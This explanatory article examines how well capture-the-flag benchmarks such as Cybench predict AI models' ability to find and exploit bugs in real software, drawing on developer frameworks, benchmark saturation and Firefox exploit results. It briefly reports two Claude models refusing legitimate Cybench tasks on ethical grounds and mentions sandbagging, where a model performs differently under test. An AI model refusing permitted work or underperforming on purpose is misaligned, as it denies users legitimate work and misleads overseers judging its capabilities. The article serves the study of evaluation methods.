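# How well capture-the-flag tests predict whether AI can find and exploit bugs in real software

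## What capture-the-flag tests are and what they are asked to predict

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a computer security puzzle. Its designer builds a small program, website or file, plants a weakness in it, and hides a secret string called the flag where only someone who uses that weakness can reach it. People have competed at such puzzles since the 1990s. Since 2023 researchers have also used them to measure how well AI models can hack, and AI developers and government institutes use such results when they judge how dangerous a model is. They are mainly concerned about the browsers, operating systems and servers in daily use, where nobody has planted a flaw. People disagree about how well a puzzle score predicts what a model could do alone against that software, and the answer depends on assumptions that usually go unstated.

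### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something its owner did not allow, such as showing one customer another customer's records. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to cause such an effect. One of the most serious effects is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any instructions they choose on the target machine. Many flaws never lead to code execution. Turning a known flaw into a working exploit is a separate task, which security specialists call weaponizing, and it can be harder than finding the flaw.

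Specialists also sort vulnerabilities by who knows about them. A zero-day is one that the software's maintainers do not know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. An N-day is already public and usually has a patch, but attackers can still use it against anyone who has not installed the patch. The distinction matters for AI testing because a model can start from a public description of an N-day but has to find a zero-day in the code without that help.

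Modern software also contains mitigations, which are built-in defences that make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. For example, many operating systems load the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker who has found a memory flaw still does not know which addresses to target. The safety rules of AI developers repeatedly refer to "hardened" systems, meaning systems with several such defences in place.

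### The parts of a task

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. Each task has a short description of the goal, some starter files, and an evaluator, a small program that holds the correct flag. The model works as an agent, which means that it writes a command, the test computer runs it, and the output goes into the model's memory before the model writes the next command. The software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory is called the scaffold, or harness. In the first Cybench experiments, the scaffold gave each model a Linux command line, kept only the opening prompt and the last three exchanges in memory, and stopped the run after 15 rounds.

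In an invented example, a puzzle designer builds a library website and puts the flag on a page that only the librarian should see. The prompt gives the agent the site's address, an instruction to capture the flag, and a copy of the source code. The designer has replaced the flag in that copy with a dummy string, so reading the files is not enough. The agent reads them, finds a flawed check on the login page, and writes a request to exploit it. It tries the request on its own copy of the site, where the first attempt fails. The agent uses the error message to correct the request and gets the dummy flag. It then sends the same request to the live site and receives the real flag. The agent submits this flag, and the evaluator gives a score of 1 because it matches the stored answer.

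If the strings had differed, the score would have been 0, however close the agent had come. Zhang and colleagues wrote intermediate questions for their tasks, such as which file holds the flaw, so they could give partial credit, but the main score counts only complete solutions found without the help of these questions. In their first experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%).

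The rules for submitting a flag vary slightly. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) describes a set-up in which an agent can try again after submitting a wrong flag. In Cybench, a submitted answer ends the task, though the evaluator also awards the point if the flag appears in a command's output. In both cases, the score depends only on the string, not on how the agent found it.

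### From student competitions to AI test sets

Human contests come in two main formats. In an attack-defence contest, each team protects its own services while breaking into the other teams' services. In a jeopardy contest, teams choose from a board of separate puzzles and earn points for each flag they find. The best-known AI test sets come from jeopardy contests, because a self-contained puzzle is easy to reuse outside the event. Automated systems competed even before language models arrived. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which such systems found and patched flaws without human help.

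CTF puzzles entered language-model testing through *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), which presents a general framework for testing models that write code and react to its output. The paper adds hacking puzzles near the end to show that the framework could also handle other kinds of task. The resulting set, InterCode-CTF, has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs for high school students. GPT-4 solved 40 of them, according to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026). The tasks are small, and Zhang and colleagues note that InterCode's creators took 3.5 minutes on average to solve one. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) leaves out a few tasks that are broken and cannot be solved. Researchers were still running the set on small models in September 2026.

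A university-level set followed. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, in *NYU CTF Bench*, collected 568 challenges from CSAW, the annual security event of New York University, and kept the 200 that they could confirm were still working. Their counts by category show what a single percentage can conceal:

| Category | What the solver does | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Recovers a message by breaking or misusing an encryption scheme | 52 |
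| Reverse engineering | Works out what a compiled program does without its source code | 51 |
| Binary exploitation | Takes advantage of a flaw in a compiled program | 39 |
| Miscellaneous | Anything from data analysis to mobile apps | 24 |
| Web | Takes advantage of a flaw in a website | 19 |
| Forensics | Recovers hidden data from files or network recordings | 15 |

Binary exploitation and web tasks most closely resemble attacks on real software, and they make up 58 of the 200 tasks. A third of the tasks are cryptography and forensics puzzles, which require expertise but often don't involve finding a bug in a program. Two models with the same overall score could therefore differ considerably in their ability to find and exploit bugs in real software, which is the skill that worries policymakers most.

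For Cybench, Zhang and colleagues wanted harder and newer tasks, so they took 40 from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024 that they class as professional-level (HackTheBox's Cyber Apocalypse 2024, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert). They wrote a solution script for every task to prove it was solvable, and recorded how long the fastest human team took on each, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) observe in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* that AI companies widely adopted Cybench. Leading models have since reached the top of its scale.

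CTF tasks appeal to evaluators because they require a model to act, whereas older security tests were mostly multiple-choice quizzes. A model can know a lot about hacking without being able to do it. The models that Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested got about 70% on knowledge questions but only 20 to 40% in multi-step attack-and-defence contests. A program can also mark a CTF result instantly, without an expert. The tasks are safe too, because solving a puzzle doesn't reveal a dangerous flaw in a product that millions of people use, and the puzzles can be isolated from real machines. Yang and colleagues ran every task inside a container, a sealed-off virtual computer, because some of the commands a puzzle calls for could permanently damage a real machine.

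Capture-the-flag tests also save researchers work, because contest organisers have already written the puzzles and often published solutions. Researchers mainly have to package and check the puzzles, though this still takes considerable effort, given how many of the CSAW challenges had to be dropped. The contests also provide a human comparison. More than 3,000 students and professionals enter the first round of CSAW, and their results show which puzzles people find hard.

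None of this shows that the scores predict anything outside the contest. Zhang and colleagues argue that "carefully chosen CTFs can serve as effective proxies for real-world hacking", and they chose their tasks for this purpose, including some built on publicly catalogued flaws in real products. But they acknowledge that a CTF task typically tests one skill in isolation, while a real attack may require chaining several flaws together. In late 2025, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues described the link between benchmark results and real security work as an open problem, even though they work for a company that secures robots and have a commercial interest in such tests.

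### What developers do with the results

Several large developers have published rules on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach the High level is to remove a bottleneck on attackers by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI must then add safeguards against misuse before it releases the model.

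A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target on its own, using "novel strategies". OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

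Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has a similar target. The catastrophic outcomes it includes are partly about software flaws, and one is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of "critical zero-day vulnerabilities in current popular software", leading to large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The accompanying scenario concerns flaws that a team of human experts would take a month or more, on average, to find. Meta rates a model High if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, and will then deploy it only with working safeguards. A model below that level needs no special measures against these risks.

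Unlike the library website puzzle, OpenAI's condition requires finding flaws that nobody knows about, in many systems with modern defences. The puzzle solver knows that a flaw exists, because a designer put it there and somebody has already solved the task. The solver has a handful of files to search, whereas a browser has millions of lines of code. The puzzle may have few mitigations or none, and one success is enough. Even the Cybench tasks that use real catalogued flaws involve bugs that somebody has already found.

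Developers nevertheless treat CTF scores as evidence of what models can do against real software. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models might reach the High level, citing a rise in CTF scores from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In the post behind that story, *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach High, a level it described as including "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". The rise in scores was a sensible reason to prepare early, but it would have been a weak measure of the models' ability to develop such exploits.

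OpenAI used different evidence for its first Critical rating. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), after delaying parts of the model's development and release, and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. The September announcement cites benchmarks of exploit development and expert-led tests on a hardened browser and operating system, but does not mention any CTF score. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was revising the framework itself. The thresholds may therefore change, although the September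 announcement repeated both Critical conditions.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers and describes them as measuring "proxies" for the thresholds. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether to order slower and more expensive work such as expert testing. If the automated results stay below levels that OpenAI fixed in advance, the committee may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. A puzzle-like test can therefore matter most when its result is unremarkable, because OpenAI may not test any further. These procedures also have some legal weight, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of them to the company's obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Cyber offence is among the risks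 that document covers.

### The inference in five premises

The step from a CTF score to a claim about real software is an argument, and it is easier to judge with its premises written out:

1. The agent won the flag by solving the task, and did not find the string some other way.
2. The solution came from skill, and not from exposure to the answer during training or through a search during the test.
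3. The difficulty scale carries over, so that a puzzle people find hard corresponds to a real target of similar difficulty.
4. The set-up drew out the model's full ability.
5. Skill at puzzles transfers to finding and weaponizing bugs that nobody has planted or reported.

People use the argument for two opposite purposes, and the premises do not matter equally to both.

If a model scores 90% and a developer concludes that it is dangerous, that conclusion depends heavily on premises 1 and 2, because it would be unsupported if the agent had found the flags by accident or read the solutions. It hardly depends on premise 4, because if a clumsy scaffold held the model back, the model is even more capable than its score indicates and the conclusion still holds.

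Suppose instead that a model scores 10% and the developer concludes that it is safe. Shortcuts and leaked answers push scores up, so they cannot explain a low score, and premises 1 and 2 hardly matter. The conclusion now depends mostly on premise 4. A model gets a zero if it runs out of rounds, lacks a tool or refuses the task. In the Cybench experiments, two Claude models refused some tasks on ethical grounds, even though the prompt described the exercise as legitimate. OpenAI also studies the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model behaves differently in tests than in real use.

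Both conclusions need premises 3 and 5, but in different forms that discussions of CTF scores tend to blur. Inferring danger from a high score requires puzzle skill to be *sufficient* for real attacks, while inferring safety from a low score requires it to be *necessary* for them. Either can hold without the other. A model might solve every puzzle but be unable to navigate a codebase the size of a browser's. Another might fail at cryptography puzzles, which make up a quarter of NYU CTF Bench, and still be good at spotting mistakes in ordinary source code. The same goes for difficulty, since a contest puzzle can be much easier to exploit than a hardened operating system and much harder than a careless mistake in a real product.

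Using the scores only to compare models requires fewer assumptions. If two models take the same test under the same conditions, a large gap between their scores is some evidence that the higher-scoring model is better at hacking, provided that leaked answers, shortcuts and a poor scaffold affected both about equally. The rise from 27% to 76% supports that kind of claim, but it does not show how far either model was from the High threshold.

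The two mistakes also have different consequences. A false alarm delays a release and keeps a useful tool from the people who defend networks. False reassurance lets a developer release a model without the safeguards that its own rules would have required. OpenAI tries to guard against the second mistake by testing with the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and it still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in real-world use. A lower bound is not enough to show that a model is safe. The Safety Advisory Group also needs an estimate of how much ability the test missed, which the score does not provide.

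## Predictive validity and the problem of maximum scores

Researchers could in principle test whether CTF scores predict real ability without first settling each premise of the inference. This would measure predictive validity, which is how well a test score forecasts performance on the real task. An entrance exam has predictive validity if applicants with higher marks go on to earn better degrees, and CTF tasks have it if models with higher scores go on to find and exploit more bugs in production software.

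*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this idea, which comes from psychological testing, to machine learning. It treats models as test takers and argues that every inference from a score needs stated conditions under which it holds. Researchers understand those conditions well for the standard inference, from a sample of tasks to more tasks of the same kind. A score of 90% on 40 contest puzzles is therefore decent evidence of how a model will do on another such puzzle. Finding and exploiting bugs in a browser is a different kind of task, so claims about it need separate evidence.

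Predictive validity differs from reliability, which is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of eight security benchmarks that mostly test knowledge, found that scores changed with technical choices in how the tester ran the test. This noise weakens any forecast based on the scores. But even a perfectly reliable test can fail to predict the skill of interest, as a typing test would if someone used it to identify skilled hackers.

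Predictive validity also differs from realism. An optician's letter chart looks nothing like a road, but it predicts fairly well whether a driver will be able to read a sign. The common complaint that CTF tasks are small and artificial therefore doesn't settle whether they are useful. A realistic test can also predict poorly, for example if two unusually easy bugs determine most of the result.

### What a proper study would need

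A good study would score many models, from weak to strong, on both a CTF suite and a measure of performance on real software that shares no tasks with the suite. That measure could be the number of distinct bugs each model finds and exploits in a random sample of widely used programs. The researchers would give every model the same tools and computing budget, and settle on the real-software measure before seeing any results.

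They could then calculate a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is close to 1 when models with higher scores on one test consistently do better on the other. The precision of this estimate depends heavily on the number of models. If a study of ten models finds a correlation of 0.73, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.93, so the test could be anything from nearly useless to excellent. With 30 models, the interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.86. In practice, even these ranges are too narrow because they treat each model as an independent case, while several versions of one developer's model share training data and methods.

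A high correlation between CTF scores and real exploits wouldn't be enough to show that CTFs measure hacking ability in particular, because models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks, most of which have nothing to do with hacking, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. For pairs in different subject categories, the median was still 0.68. A mathematics test might therefore forecast hacking ability reasonably well. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks using two checks from the social sciences that address this problem. Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity means that it agrees less with tests of different abilities. A CTF suite adds information only if it forecasts real exploits better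 than a general capability score does.

The choice of models can also inflate the correlation. Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher when benchmarks cover models from a wide range of dates, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. A study that included both GPT-4 and models from 2026 would probably report a high correlation, but this would be little help to a developer comparing two current models.

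No published study appears to have correlated CTF scores with outcomes in real software across a large set of models. *POMA* (2026) perhaps has the closest design, with 55 binary-exploitation puzzles and ten tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw in real software. However, its main comparison covers only four models, and in the real-software tasks each model receives a description of the flaw, a crash log and the patch. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* tests ten models on 23 tasks and finds that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones along a single dimension. This shows that results on those tasks correlate with one another, but the study doesn't compare them with any outcome outside the tests.

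### Why a maximum score carries so little information

The formula for a correlation shows what happens when a test becomes too easy:

r = cov(X, Y) / (s_X × s_Y)

Here X is the CTF score and Y is the real-software result. The numerator is the covariance, which measures how much X and Y rise and fall together across models, and s_X and s_Y measure how widely each one varies. If every model scores 100% on the CTF suite, X does not vary, so the covariance and s_X are both zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The suite might have predicted exploitation very well among weaker models, but it cannot rank models that all get the maximum score.

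Capture-the-flag scores become weaker predictors as models' scores get closer together, even before every model reaches 100%. Suppose the correlation between these scores and performance on real software is 0.73 across a wide range of models, and a researcher then looks only at leading models, whose scores have a standard deviation 30% as large. If the underlying relationship stays the same, the standard formula for a restricted range gives a correlation of about 0.3 in that group. Chance and marking errors also account for more of the remaining differences in scores.

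A test is saturated when leading models score at or near the maximum, so that it no longer separates them. Cybench saturated quickly. Its top score in 2024 was 17.5%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 20% and Claude 4.5 at 60%. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company released only to selected partners, reported a pass@1 (the probability of success on a single attempt) of 100%. Anthropic used 35 of the 40 tasks because of limits in its testing infrastructure, and Mythos Preview solved each of them in all ten attempts.

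That result is about as reliable as a test result can be, but Anthropic still judged the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". In the same card, Anthropic reported that its earlier marking had counted some correct answers as wrong. Such errors hardly matter when two models score 20% and 60%, but they can decide which model ranks higher when the scores are 96% and 100%. By June, when Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, it had stopped running Cybench on its new models.

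Other testers ran into the same problem. David Slater, a co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, said its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). By late 2025 his team regarded those benchmarks as "totally saturated".

A test can also saturate below 100% if some of its tasks are faulty. In each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, a model gets a description of a known bug in real open-source software and must trigger it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the bug, and says the highest achievable score is probably even lower than that implies. Anthropic's results are consistent with this, since Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and its successor Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, although the newer model was clearly better at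 a harder test on Firefox.

### Equal puzzle scores, unequal Firefox results

The Firefox test also provides the clearest public example of two models with the same CTF score but very different results on real software. Mythos Preview and an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 1.00 on the Cybench subset, according to *Section 3*, an online summary that transcribes the charts in Anthropic's April card.

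Opus 4.6 found bugs in Firefox 147 that Mozilla fixed in version 148. Anthropic then asked the model to turn those bugs into exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment.

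The April card describes the repeatable version of the test. A model receives 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 found and makes 250 attempts, five from each category. In each attempt, the model must read a secret and copy it to another directory, which requires arbitrary code execution. An attempt earns 1 for a complete exploit, 0.5 for partial control of the program and 0 for no progress. The target is Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, without the process sandbox that normally confines that code. A success is therefore not a full attack on the browser. The test also does not measure whether a model can find bugs, since it supplies them.

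The card's headline figures, 84.0% for Mythos Preview and 15.2% for Opus 4.6, are higher than the counts of 181 and two exploits would give because they include partial successes. Carlini and colleagues counted 29 attempts in which Mythos Preview gained only partial control. Adding these to the 181 complete exploits gives 210 out of 250, or 84.0%, while the complete exploits alone make 72.4%. For Opus 4.6, 15.2% is 38 attempts. *Firefox 147*, a companion page to *Section 3*, gives that model's rate of full code execution as 0.8%, which is two attempts, so the other 36 were partial successes.

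| Firefox 147 test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs: partial or full success | 4.4% | 15.2% | 84.0% |
| All bugs: full code execution | about 0% | 0.8% | 72.4% |
| Two most-used bugs removed: partial or full success | 12.0% | 7.6% | 85.2% |
| Two most-used bugs removed: full code execution | 0.8% | about 0% | 4.4% |

Mythos Preview's lead is about fivefold when partial successes are included and ninetyfold when only full successes count. The result is fairly repeatable. When Anthropic retested Mythos Preview for its June card, the model produced full exploits in 70.8% of attempts, a difference of four exploits from the earlier test.

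Almost every successful run used the same two bugs, even when the model had started from a different crash. After Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview's rate of full code execution fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, though it still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts (lower half of the table). The 250 attempts are therefore much weaker evidence than 250 attempts on unrelated bugs would be. By Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview could use four distinct bugs to run code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

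Removing the two bugs reversed the order of the two weaker models. Sonnet 4.6 trailed Opus 4.6 by 4.4% to 15.2% with them and led by 12.0% to 7.6% without them. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two bugs as the most promising and used up its attempts on them without being able to finish. Without those bugs, it explored others and did better. This is a problem for any study of predictive validity, because a CTF score cannot consistently predict an outcome that changes with the choice of two bugs.

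Mythos Preview also outperformed Opus 4.6 on software other than Firefox. Carlini and colleagues ran Anthropic's models on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash in each on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 157 successes for Mythos Preview and 15 for Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known vulnerabilities in real software. That lead of about tenfold is probably more typical than the ninetyfold lead on Firefox.

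Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and the results supported its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Even so, the Opus 4.6 results are strong evidence that a near-perfect Cybench score is not enough to show that a model can exploit even a partly defended browser engine. Opus 4.6 solved the Cybench puzzles essentially every time but almost never completed a Firefox exploit.

### What the other public pairs can show

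Comparisons that include models below the ceiling look better for CTF tests. The April card gives results for four Claude models on both Cybench and CyberGym, with the chart values again from *Section 3*:

| Model | Cybench, 35 puzzles | CyberGym, known bugs in real software | Firefox 147, full code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.51 | — |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.65 | about 0% |
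| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.00 | 0.83 | 72.4% |

The Firefox comparison left out Opus 4.5. Across all four models, a higher Cybench score always goes with a higher CyberGym score, and the rank correlation is about 0.95. This isn't conclusive, because four models would line up this well about one time in 12 even if the two tests were unrelated. The models also come from a single developer and improved in many other ways at the same time, so a test of ordinary programming might have produced the same order. Despite the high correlation, the two models that a safety committee would most need to tell apart are tied on Cybench.

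The last column shows a further difficulty. There was hardly any period when both tests separated the leading models, which is necessary for measuring a correlation between them. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were at or near the top of Cybench but at the bottom of the Firefox test, where almost no model succeeded. The Firefox results then rose very quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports full exploits in 52.4% of attempts for Claude Opus 5, 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 98.0% for Mythos 5.1. By then Cybench scores could not rise any further to reflect the improvement, and Firefox scores were also close to the maximum.

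None of these models produced many Firefox exploits while scoring well below the maximum on Cybench. A low CTF score might therefore have been some reassurance about a model's ability to develop exploits, even though a perfect score was poor evidence of that ability. But only two of the models had a known Cybench score below 1.00, and both scored at least 0.89, so the data provide almost no evidence about models with low scores.

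Harder puzzles keep models further from the maximum score. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert tier of the test suite run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on those tasks. On ExploitGym, the model succeeded on 157 vulnerabilities, 17% of the total. ExploitGym's creators estimate that only 60 to 70% of the vulnerabilities allow code execution, so Epoch AI sets the maximum at 65%, which raises Mythos Preview's share to about 27%. Both shares are far below 73%, so a success rate on puzzles cannot be used to estimate the success rate on real bugs, even if the two turn out to rank models in the same order.

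The 73% and 157 figures may come from different versions of the model. Epoch AI points out that testers used two versions of Mythos Preview, an early checkpoint and the much stronger one that partners received in April. The AISI evaluation probably used the early checkpoint, since the model failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that the April version later completed in three of ten attempts.

This mix-up affected the debate over whether Mythos Preview was really ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sceptics pointed out that the two were level on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's explanation is that some of the comparisons used the early checkpoint and many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. *ExploitBench* (Lee, 2026), a harder test, did separate them. It grades progress towards an exploit in 16 steps on 41 bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview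 averaged 9.90 steps and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the bugs and GPT-5.5 on two. The size of the gap depends on the scaffold, but it is large in every published version.

Epoch AI also combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including both CTF suites and tests on real software, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index is useful for comparing models that took different tests, but it can't show whether CTF scores predict the ability to exploit real software, because Epoch AI built it on the assumption that all the benchmarks reflect one underlying ability. Epoch AI adds that no unsaturated benchmark measures how well models find bugs in source code, so it is even harder to determine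 whether CTF scores predict the ability to find bugs than the ability to exploit them.

### Expert judgement in place of measurement

Some researchers need a number for real-world risk before anyone has measured the link, so they ask experts to estimate it. Murray and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI or at security and policy organisations, built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each one multiplies four quantities to get the expected damage in dollars per year:

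expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

They first estimated each quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. They then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. They generally used BountyBench for estimates involving exploitation and production systems, and Cybench for those involving cryptography or the creative use of tools.

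For one of the nine scenarios, nine security experts gave estimates with ranges of uncertainty, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. A simulation then drew thousands of combinations from the estimates to produce a range for the total harm.

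Small differences in judgement can have large effects in such a model. In an invented example, an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and each has a 50% chance, so the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. An expert might judge that an AI model with a certain Cybench score would raise each chance to 60%, although the score does not establish that figure. The total would then rise to almost 8%, and the expected harm would grow two and a half times, before accounting for any increase in the number of attackers.

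The conversion from score to probability rests on several assumptions, most of which Murray and colleagues state openly:

- **The hardest solved task represents the model's overall ability.** A model that solves one difficult puzzle and fails several easier ones does not fit this picture well.
- **The fastest human team's time represents difficulty.** A puzzle can take long because it is tedious, and the time comes from the best team, not a typical one. BountyBench has no comparable measure, so language models ranked its tasks and an expert checked part of the ranking.
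- **Skill carries over to steps that neither benchmark tests.** Tricking an employee into revealing a password is one example.
- **Attackers can use everything the model is able to do.** Safeguards do not hold them back.

With these assumptions, the estimates showed added risk from the AI systems of 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios, and considerably more risk once a model solves every benchmark task. The experts disagreed much more about quantities like the number of attackers than about probabilities. Their disagreement also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task, so they were least certain about the most capable models. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They argue that explicit figures at least let experts see where they disagree, which is an advantage over a policy threshold that relies on the same judgement without stating it.

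Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found such hidden judgements when they reviewed AI companies' safety frameworks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They write that many thresholds rest only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have weak links to empirical evidence. In Meta's 2025 framework, which they reviewed, the capability that would enable an automated attack on a well-protected corporate network is the ability to solve complex CTF challenges at a professional level. Jackson and colleagues propose combining benchmarks with other evidence, such as expert testing and records of real attacks, in a probability model that analysts update as new information arrives.

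Expert estimates need updating when models reach the maximum score on the test they are based on. Murray and colleagues chose Cybench partly because models had not yet saturated it. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have since both reached the maximum score, so an estimate based only on Cybench would give an attacker the same chance of success with either model.

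## The steps from a bug to a working exploit

Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tied on Cybench, but in the Firefox 147 comparison Opus 4.6 produced two exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. Such a gap is possible because an attack on real software takes several steps that require different skills. Capturing a flag shows only that the agent completed the challenge, usually by a much shorter route than a real attack would take. Whether skill at these challenges transfers to real software therefore needs to be checked separately for each step.

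### What a single flag merges

An attacker who starts with nothing but the program itself may have to do six things:

| Step | In real software | In a typical CTF task |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Search up to millions of lines of code, which may hold no usable flaw | Mostly gone: there are a few files, and one of them certainly has a flaw |
| Triggering it | Write an input that reaches the flawed code and makes the program misbehave | Present, in a small program |
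| Judging it | Decide whether the misbehaviour could ever lead to harm | Gone: the designer has made sure that it can |
| Building control | Turn the misbehaviour into an ability to read or change data at will | Present in binary exploitation tasks, usually in a short form |
| Defeating mitigations | Get past defences that engineers have added over decades | Varies: the designer picks the defences and leaves a way through |
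| Chaining | Combine several flaws when one is not enough | Uncommon outside the hardest tasks |

Simple attacks skip some of these steps. Lee points out that exploiting a web flaw is essentially a single step, in which the attacker either gets into the database or doesn't. Exploiting a browser or operating system kernel usually requires most of the steps.

Since each step depends on the ones before it, the chance of a working exploit is a product. In simplified form, with the bar meaning "given that the previous step succeeded":

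P(exploit) = P(find) × P(trigger | find) × P(control | trigger) × P(defeat mitigations | control)

When a designer plants one small, solvable flaw in a puzzle, an agent's chance of finding it is close to 1, and its chance of completing each later step also rises. If an agent solves 90% of such puzzles but has only a 5% chance of finding a usable flaw in a browser, its overall chance of exploiting the browser cannot exceed 5%, however good it is at the later steps.

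*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes CTF tests as working under a "presumption of guilt", because the agent knows that its target is vulnerable. In some of its 32 tasks, vulnerable machines share a network with fully patched ones, and the agent has to work out which are worth attacking. The seven models tested did worse on networks than on single machines, and none got past a web firewall in the three tasks that had one. Those models are now far out of date, but the design shows that a test can include patched machines and firewalls and still be marked automatically.

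How well a CTF challenge predicts the ability to exploit production software depends on how much of the work the designer has already done. A binary exploitation puzzle requires the same kind of reasoning about memory on a smaller scale, so Lee's description of CTF challenges as "important but orthogonal" to exploiting production software seems too strong. PACEbench and ExploitGym both use flags to check success on real bugs, so the flag itself doesn't make a test a poor predictor.

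### Triggering a bug that somebody has described

CyberGym tests only the second step. It uses 1,507 known bugs from 188 open-source projects, and the agent succeeds if it writes an input that crashes the program. The agent does not have to find the bug or turn the crash into an exploit.

The best score was about 20% at first, according to Lee. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that by June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's version of GPT-5.5 for verified defenders, had reached 85.6%. Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Because some of the tasks are faulty, scores can't rise much further.

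So leading models can trigger most bugs of this kind once somebody has described them. Defenders also need that ability, for example to confirm a bug report. But a crash proves only that an attacker can reach the flaw. A fuzzer, a program that feeds software random inputs until something breaks, can often cause a crash without any understanding of the code.

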